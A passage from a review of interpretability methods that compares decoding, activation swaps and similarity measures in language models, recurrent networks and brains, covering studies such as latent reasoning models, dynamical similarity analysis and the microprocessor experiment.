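Good controls include donors that share the decoded variable but differ in other ways, for which the swap should have no effect. They also include donors that differ only in that variable, for which the swap should change behaviour.

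*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports problems with both shifts and swaps. It studied the language model Qwen3.5-4B as it wrote out its reasoning on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, one decoder identified that candidate with 96.6% accuracy. Another decoder, trained on the same states to identify the final answer, reached only 22.1%, where chance was 18.6%. High accuracy in decoding "the answer" may therefore reflect a word the model is about to write instead of a decision it has made. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern on multiple-choice questions, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate mentioned.

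Han and colleagues then tried to change the model's choice by shifting its activity towards another candidate. To check the method, they first applied the shift at the point where the model writes its final answer. The shift changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the decoded information.

Han and colleagues next replaced the whole state at one layer with the state from just before a mention of a different candidate. The model named that candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the state came from a random position in the same text. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. But activity just before a name must contain the information that later layers use to produce it, so the change in the next mention is largely expected. They also did not specify in advance how small an effect on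 the final answer would count as no effect. The intervention therefore does not show whether the model had already made its decision.

### Decoding and causal effects in a counting network

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared decoding with swaps in every layer of a transformer that counts objects in images. The layers of this non-recurrent network run in sequence, much like successive time steps. The network keeps one vector for each image patch and a summary vector from which it produces the count.

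In a typical test, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and a second contained only the same square. When the researchers moved the square's middle-layer activity from the first image into the second, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. Since the square was the same in both images, the moved activity must have carried some information about the total.

| Activity | Layers | Accuracy of decoding the count | Effect of swapping |
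|---|---|---|---|
| Object patches | Middle | Low | Changes the answer |
| Object patches | Final | Above 90% | None |
| Summary vector | Middle | About 90% or higher | None |
| Summary vector | Final | High | Changes the answer |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, the network is still collecting information from the object patches. A change to a patch at that stage can reach the output, while later layers overwrite a change to the summary vector. By the final layers, the network no longer uses the patches. A GRU could behave the same way. If its update gate is about to replace a unit's activity, swapping that activity has little effect, even if a decoder can read it perfectly.

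The evidence for information that is decodable but unused is stronger than the evidence for information that is used but not decodable. Huang and Chang's decoders had to identify the exact count from 1 to 10, while a swap only had to change the answer from one count to another. The decoders also had only about 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, so a linear decoder could easily overfit. A better decoder might have found more information in the middle layers.

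### Five principles for inferring mechanisms

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines lessons from neuroscience and artificial networks into five principles. All five require first asking how much a result depends on how it was measured. For example, the results of a swap can vary with the donor input and the measure of success.

| Principle | Example |
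|---|---|
| Treat the choice of what to study (a unit, direction or circuit) as a hypothesis | Two single units carried grammatical number over long distances in the LSTM |
| Distinguish represented information from used information | Category was decodable from many voxels that showed no link to reaction time |
| Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role | Silencing Nif disrupted the song, although Nif is not needed to produce it |
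| Distinguish the roles of the parts from their organisation | Either hemisphere can hold a plan and restore it in the other |
| Look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the first choice | Five Sokoban networks had the same kinds of channels and kernels |

The third principle adds most to the usual advice to "test causally". Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state which operation a component performs, then predict when and where an intervention should have effects and what it should leave unchanged. Even then, other parts of the network can interfere with the test. When researchers disable attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs.

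The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, and Hu and colleagues don't expect every study to address all of them. They are mainly useful for identifying which questions an experiment leaves unanswered. Langdon and Engel tested their inferred circuit further than most studies do, by predicting how changing particular connections would alter choices.

### Language models that feed back their hidden states

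Some language models now reason partly without words. A latent reasoning model uses its final hidden state as the next input, where an ordinary model would use the word it has just written. It does this several times before answering. Researchers call these states latent thoughts.

Decoding seemed to show how two such models, Coconut and CODI, reason. On problems that required finding routes through graphs, the probabilities read out after each of Coconut's thoughts appeared to spread over several possible next nodes before narrowing to the right ones, as in a search that follows many branches at once. Applying CODI's output layer to its latent thoughts on arithmetic problems often gave the correct intermediate results, as if the thoughts were a scratchpad.

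In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of both models and compared them with controls. One control, Pause-as-Thought, had the same training schedule as Coconut but received fixed learned vectors in place of its own hidden states. It showed the same search-like pattern, and intermediate arithmetic results could be read from its activity more often overall than from CODI's. Another kept Coconut's feedback but had its training stages shuffled, and its search-like pattern reversed. The patterns are therefore not evidence that feeding back hidden states produces a search or a scratchpad.

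They then removed all the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Graphs, with thoughts | Graphs, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-Thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

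Coconut could do the graph task without its thoughts, even though they had looked most like a search there. It did worse at arithmetic without them, but part of the drop may be because removing them gave the model an unfamiliar kind of input. This explanation fits the result for the version trained with mixed stages, which had probably seen more examples with fewer thoughts and improved when they were removed.

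Swaps provide better evidence that the arithmetic thoughts affect the output. Aswal and colleagues gave each model one problem but inserted activity from its run on another. Swapping all the latent thoughts at once moved the outputs of Coconut and CODI strongly towards those for the other problem. The same swap had no effect on the graph task.

Aswal and colleagues also found the directions in each thought that most affected the model's error and multiplied the activity along them by factors from 0 to 100. On arithmetic, removing these directions (a factor of 0) lowered accuracy, while removing equally many random directions did not. On graphs, removal was harmless, but large factors changed the answers of Coconut and Pause-as-Thought much more often than they did along random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a model's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree. The removal results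 support this better than the amplification results, because large factors can push the model into unnatural states and, on arithmetic, amplifying random directions changed answers about as often as amplifying the selected ones.

The models were small and used only six latent thoughts, so larger models may behave differently. The results still matter for safety, because latent reasoning leaves no written steps for people to monitor.

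### Repeated layers and state-space models

A concept that stays readable from one pass of a looped transformer to the next may still have no effect. Aswal and colleagues cite a case in which readings from the Jacobian lens, the method used to track "Italy" through Ouro, suggested a strategy, but interventions on the same directions did not support it. Researchers should also test an intervention at several passes, because a later pass can restore a removed concept from activity stored for other words.

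State-space models, such as Mamba, are closer to traditional recurrent networks. Each layer carries a state from word to word with an update of the form

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t),

where A(t) and B(t) can depend on the layer's current input x(t). This makes the effect of a shift unusually easy to calculate. If a researcher adds δ to one layer's state and keeps the text the same, the difference in that layer's state after n words is

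A(t+n) … A(t+2) A(t+1) δ.

If A multiplies the relevant part of the state by 0.01 at even one word, the shift nearly disappears, and a behavioural test after that word would miss any earlier effect. The formula covers only the state of the altered layer. Later layers transform its output nonlinearly, so measuring the effect on the model's answer still requires an experiment.

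## Comparing brains with trained recurrent networks

Researchers can calculate how a shift fades in a state-space model because they know its update rule and can read its whole state. Neuroscientists don't know a brain's update rule and can't read its whole state, which severely limits some methods but barely affects others.

### Differences in access

An experimenter records only a sample of a brain's neurons, often a few hundred. But if a few shared signals drive a large population, a small number of measurements is enough to decode them, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019) note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*.

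Analysing dynamics from a sample is harder, because the next state may depend on neurons outside it. Take the two units whose activity rotates by 30 degrees at every step, and suppose an experimenter records only the first. When its activity is 0, the other unit's is either 1 or −1, and the first unit's next activity is −0.5 or 0.5 accordingly. The recorded value alone can't predict which. Adding the previous step solves the problem:

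h₁(t+1) = 1.73 h₁(t) − h₁(t−1).

Delay embedding uses past activity to stand in for unrecorded units. It works perfectly here because there is no noise and only one unit is missing. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that dynamics reconstructed from a very sparse sample can differ widely from the true ones, even if the analyst knows the true equations.

Animals also perform a limited number of noisy trials, so overfitting is a greater danger than with an artificial network, which can supply unlimited examples. However, Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that to study noise correlations in most artificial networks, a researcher would have to add noise, and that the results would depend heavily on the kind of noise added.

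Fixed-point analysis needs an update rule, and for a brain, researchers have to fit one to recordings. A model can fit the recordings well and still have the wrong connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, in which one population of neurons, ePT, sends input to another, lPT. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied on spurious connections within lPT. Another model started from a map of which ePT cells connect to which lPT cells, but not how strongly. It recovered the signs of the connections and the pattern of their strengths. It also settled correctly after a large disturbance, while the unconstrained model oscillated.

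Even a partial wiring diagram can therefore help a great deal, but a wiring diagram does not amount to an explanation, even when it is complete. He and colleagues cite the worm *C. elegans*, whose full map of neurons and connections was not enough to explain its behaviour.

Cell types matter for the downstream-neuron argument. By Dale's principle, a neuron either excites all the cells it contacts or inhibits them all, while a unit in an ordinary artificial network can do both. A single downstream cell therefore could not directly copy a decoder with weights (1, −1) on two excitatory neurons. It would need an inhibitory neuron to relay the second signal.

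The principle also affects the connections that training produces. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks with recurrent weights

W = QD,

where Q has no negative entries and D is a diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s that makes each unit excitatory or inhibitory. Earlier networks of this kind fixed the signs before training, but here training could change them. The networks matched ordinary ones on a set of 20 cognitive tasks. When they had to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, they formed two groups of units, one for each choice, with mostly excitation within each group and inhibition between them. Ordinary networks had no such clear division. An ordinary network might therefore be a fair model of a brain area's population activity and a poor model of its wiring.

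The activity of most units is a continuous number, comparable to a firing rate. Networks of such units produce no spikes, so researchers cannot analyze spike timing in them, and Lindsay notes that analyses of brain rhythms are also hard to reproduce.

Brains and artificial networks differ most in how researchers can intervene on them. In an artificial network, a researcher can set one unit or one direction to an exact value and measure the effect everywhere. Electrical stimulation of a brain affects many cells at once and can saturate nearby electrodes. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026), which analyses recordings from inside people's skulls, leaves out the channels at active stimulation sites for this reason, so data are missing exactly where the experimenter changed the activity. Removing a decoded direction or swapping part of a state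 requires far more control than this stimulation provides.

### What similarity measures ignore

Many studies avoid these difficulties by comparing a brain with a trained network and treating a close match as evidence that both work the same way. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so the comparison has to ignore the identities of individual units and neurons, and similarity measures differ in how much else they ignore.

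Representational similarity analysis measures how different the activity is for every pair of conditions. This gives one table of differences for the brain and one for the network, and the score is the correlation between the tables. A closely related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), works on the activity directly. Let X and Y hold the two systems' activity, with one row per condition, one column per neuron or unit, and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

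CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Rotating either system's activity leaves the score unchanged.

Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sum of the neurons and the weighted sum of the units that correlate most strongly. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with those before. The score is usually the average correlation. Rotating the activity or stretching it along particular directions doesn't change the score. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the weakest principal components, typically keeping about 95% of the variance.

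Suppose one network represents two bits as (b₁, b₂) and another represents them as (b₁, 0.2 b₂). Canonical correlation analysis finds two perfect correlations. High-variance signals dominate CKA, so it is 0.73, barely above the 0.71 it would be if the second network did not represent b₂ at all. SVCCA discards b₂ from the second network because b₁ accounts for 96% of the variance there, so it compares only b₁ and finds a perfect match.

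All these measures can miss differences in dynamics. For example, suppose two networks each have two units whose activity fades without input. In the first network, the units keep 0.9 and 0.5 of their activity at each step, while in the second, both keep 0.9. If both networks start from the same four states, (±1, ±1), canonical correlation analysis gives a perfect match at any later step, because one set of states is a stretched version of the other. Yet the second unit's memory time is 1.4 steps in the first network and 9.5 in the second.

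Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the rules by which states change. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe the steps:

1. Combine each state with the states just before it, as in delay embedding. In this larger space, a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics.
2. Keep the main components of the combined states.
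3. Fit a matrix A that predicts the components at each step from those at the step before.
4. Rotate or reflect one system's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference:

d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖.

If the fitted matrices for the two fading networks contain only the networks' factors, d is 0.4. A third network with the first network's factors, 0.5 and 0.9, in the opposite order would be at distance 0 from the first, because C can swap the units.

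This basic version has no term for inputs. The running-total network and the copying network from the discussion of dynamics both go through the values 1, 2 and 3, so the distance between them on those data is 0, even though they follow different rules. DSA could make the same error on recordings from a brain area that receives strong input from elsewhere.

### Shared fixed points, different geometry

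Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) examined how closely we should expect two systems to match just because they perform the same task. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, they trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks were simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs or a design with only an update gate. They also differed in size, random starting weights, the penalty on large weights and the units' nonlinearity, which was either tanh or a function that sets negative sums to zero. The tasks with eight memories and with sine waves came from Sussillo and Barak. In the third task, the context determined which of two noisy inputs the network had to add up and which it had to ignore.

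SVCCA grouped the networks by architecture and nonlinearity on all three tasks. The nonlinearity could even matter more than training. When simple recurrent networks received the third task's inputs, trained and untrained ReLU networks resembled each other more than they resembled tanh networks. A high SVCCA score between a brain and a trained network may therefore have little to do with the task. Comparing the brain with an untrained network as well is an easy way to check this.

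Fixed points varied much less. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where it went. The resulting map showed the fixed points and the probabilities of moving between them, but not the shape of the paths. The maps were very similar across architectures, with the same kind of stable points and saddles that Sussillo and Barak had found. The sine-wave networks also all worked much like Sussillo and Barak's.

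The agreement was weaker in the third task. All the architectures formed approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the fixed points depended on the nonlinearity. Simple networks stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks used many such directions.

These results support the idea of a shared solution for simple tasks, but the method of comparison made agreement somewhat easier to find. It required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% with an unusual number, which may have been the ones that solved the task differently. The memory task also allows little variation in solutions, since a network that must hold any of eight memories indefinitely needs eight stable states of some kind.

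The findings also limit what a match between a trained network and a brain can show. Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that a property shared by all the architectures should appear in any brain circuit that solves the task, and that only properties that vary between architectures could help identify the brain's own. A line attractor in the cortex would then be good evidence of how the cortex solves the task, but not of which architecture it has.

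### How many solutions a task permits

Later studies found less agreement. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks that networks with identical settings solved in qualitatively different ways. A network's activity during familiar stimuli partly revealed which solution it had found, which is encouraging because neuroscientists can record such activity. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used DSA to compare networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock. Only some of the networks stored information in the timing of an oscillation.

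Some features of a network's solution can recur across training runs more reliably than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to switch between rhythms, letting each unit learn its own speed. Units of many speeds took part in the theta rhythm, while fast units drove the beta and gamma rhythms. The theta population's relative independence largely persisted across training runs, but other parts of the internal structure varied. The paper compares this with degeneracy in biology, where circuits with different structures perform the same function. Analysing a single network would not have shown which features were reliable.

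Networks can also agree for reasons other than the task. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), training tends to produce solutions with few, low-dimensional structures, and on many neuroscience tasks this bias makes nearly all networks converge on the same minimal solution. Pagan and colleagues' trained networks, for example, learned only some of the solutions that fit the recordings. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained all their networks by gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, so this bias could explain some of the universality they found. Animals learn by other means and may not share this bias.

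Answering such questions means comparing thousands of networks, and 2,880 networks form over four million pairs. The original DSA is too slow for that because it corrects the matrix C after every small adjustment to keep it an exact rotation. It also requires the user to choose how many components to keep. Behrad and colleagues' faster version finds C with less computation and sets the number of components automatically, using a threshold based on what noise alone would produce. In a test on a three-dimensional chaotic system spread across 128 simulated measurements, the threshold correctly gave three components under moderate noise. The new method was also unaffected by changes in the shape of a ring of fixed points but detected when the ring turned into a line. Since DSA needs no search for fixed points, it can include the unusual networks that the 2019 comparison discarded.

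### The microprocessor study

If researchers can't be sure what a method reveals about a brain, they can try it on a system they already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation of all its 3,510 transistors as it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the simulation as if it were a brain.

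| Method | Result | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | They perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition |
| Measuring each transistor's tuning | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
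| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator (which holds results) does not affect the registers (which store numbers) | It does |
| Reducing the activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real |

Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The last row matters most for population decoding because the method found real variables, but knowing that the chip's activity contains a clock signal explains almost nothing about how the chip computes.

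Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ greatly from processors, for instance in that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) mentions the objection that a brain is not a processor, but defends testing methods on known systems. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* calls brains "nothing like computers", yet recommends learning from how engineers understand computers, through several levels of description with precise translations between them.

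The objection is stronger for some methods than for others. It doesn't justify inferring "the transistor is for this game" from "this game needs the transistor", which would be wrong in any system whose parts have general uses. But population methods rely on many elements sharing the work. Removing a single transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas Barrett and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed more than 85% of an artificial network's parameters with little loss of performance. A method that relies on such redundancy could fail on the chip and still work on a cortex.

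The choice of task also made the chip harder to analyze. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting up three games exercises many functions at once, and that a program repeating one mathematical operation might have made the removals more informative. A small neural circuit can be easier to explain than a chip. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* responded to their challenge by analyzing the circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks a fruit fly's heading. It derived the circuit's effective structure and found connection strengths that make it work as a ring attractor, a ring of stable states that can store a direction. However, the study used engineering techniques, so it is not evidence that the standard tools of neuroscience would have succeeded.

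### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay proposes artificial networks as better test systems. Like neurons, their units add up weighted inputs and respond nonlinearly, and training gives the networks abilities that nobody designed by hand. The networks only have to satisfy a method's assumptions, even if they work differently from brains, just as one method can apply to two species that solve a task differently.

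Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, which seems to defeat the purpose of a test. Lindsay considers it an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer the analysis towards it. Instead of comparing the result with a known answer, they should use it to predict the effect of a new experiment. Lindsay distinguishes four outcomes:

- The analysis gives no interpretable result.
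- It offers an intuition but suggests no experiment.
- It suggests an experiment, which fails.
- It suggests an experiment, which succeeds.

For example, suppose an analysis of a network that classifies noisy images of digits separates components for the digit from components for the noise. Removing the noise components should improve the network's accuracy. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and report every result, so that failures don't go unpublished.

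Several experiments described earlier fit this scale, although they were not designed for it. Langdon and Engel's inferred circuit reached the highest level, while the search-like pattern in the latent reasoning model Coconut reached only the third.

Tests of single-unit tuning have given discouraging results. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed units one at a time from image-recognition networks. A unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor predictor of how much the network's overall accuracy depended on that unit. The researchers found only a weak relationship between selectivity and the drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class.

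Similarity scores have also done poorly at identifying architectures. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a known image-recognition network and tried to identify its architecture from six candidates. The correct candidate had the same architecture as the target but, in nearly all cases, different random starting weights. With linear regression, which predicts each unit of the target from the candidate's activity, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers. But for some layers of ResNet18, a feedforward network, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest. A neuroscientist who got the same scores from a brain area might have concluded that it was recurrent. With CKA, the correct architecture scored highest for every target tested, though some wrong ones came close.

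This test was easy because there was no noise and the right answer was among the candidates. Neither is true of brain recordings, and networks' scores can be so close that small errors matter. When the researchers compared many networks with recordings from three later areas of the monkey visual system, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03 in each area.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) concluded that recovering a system's hidden states doesn't guarantee that a model has found the mechanism that drives them. The paper used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how a neuron produces a spike, as the known system. It trained models on the current entering the cell and the resulting voltage, then tested whether they recovered the equations' hidden variables and dynamics.
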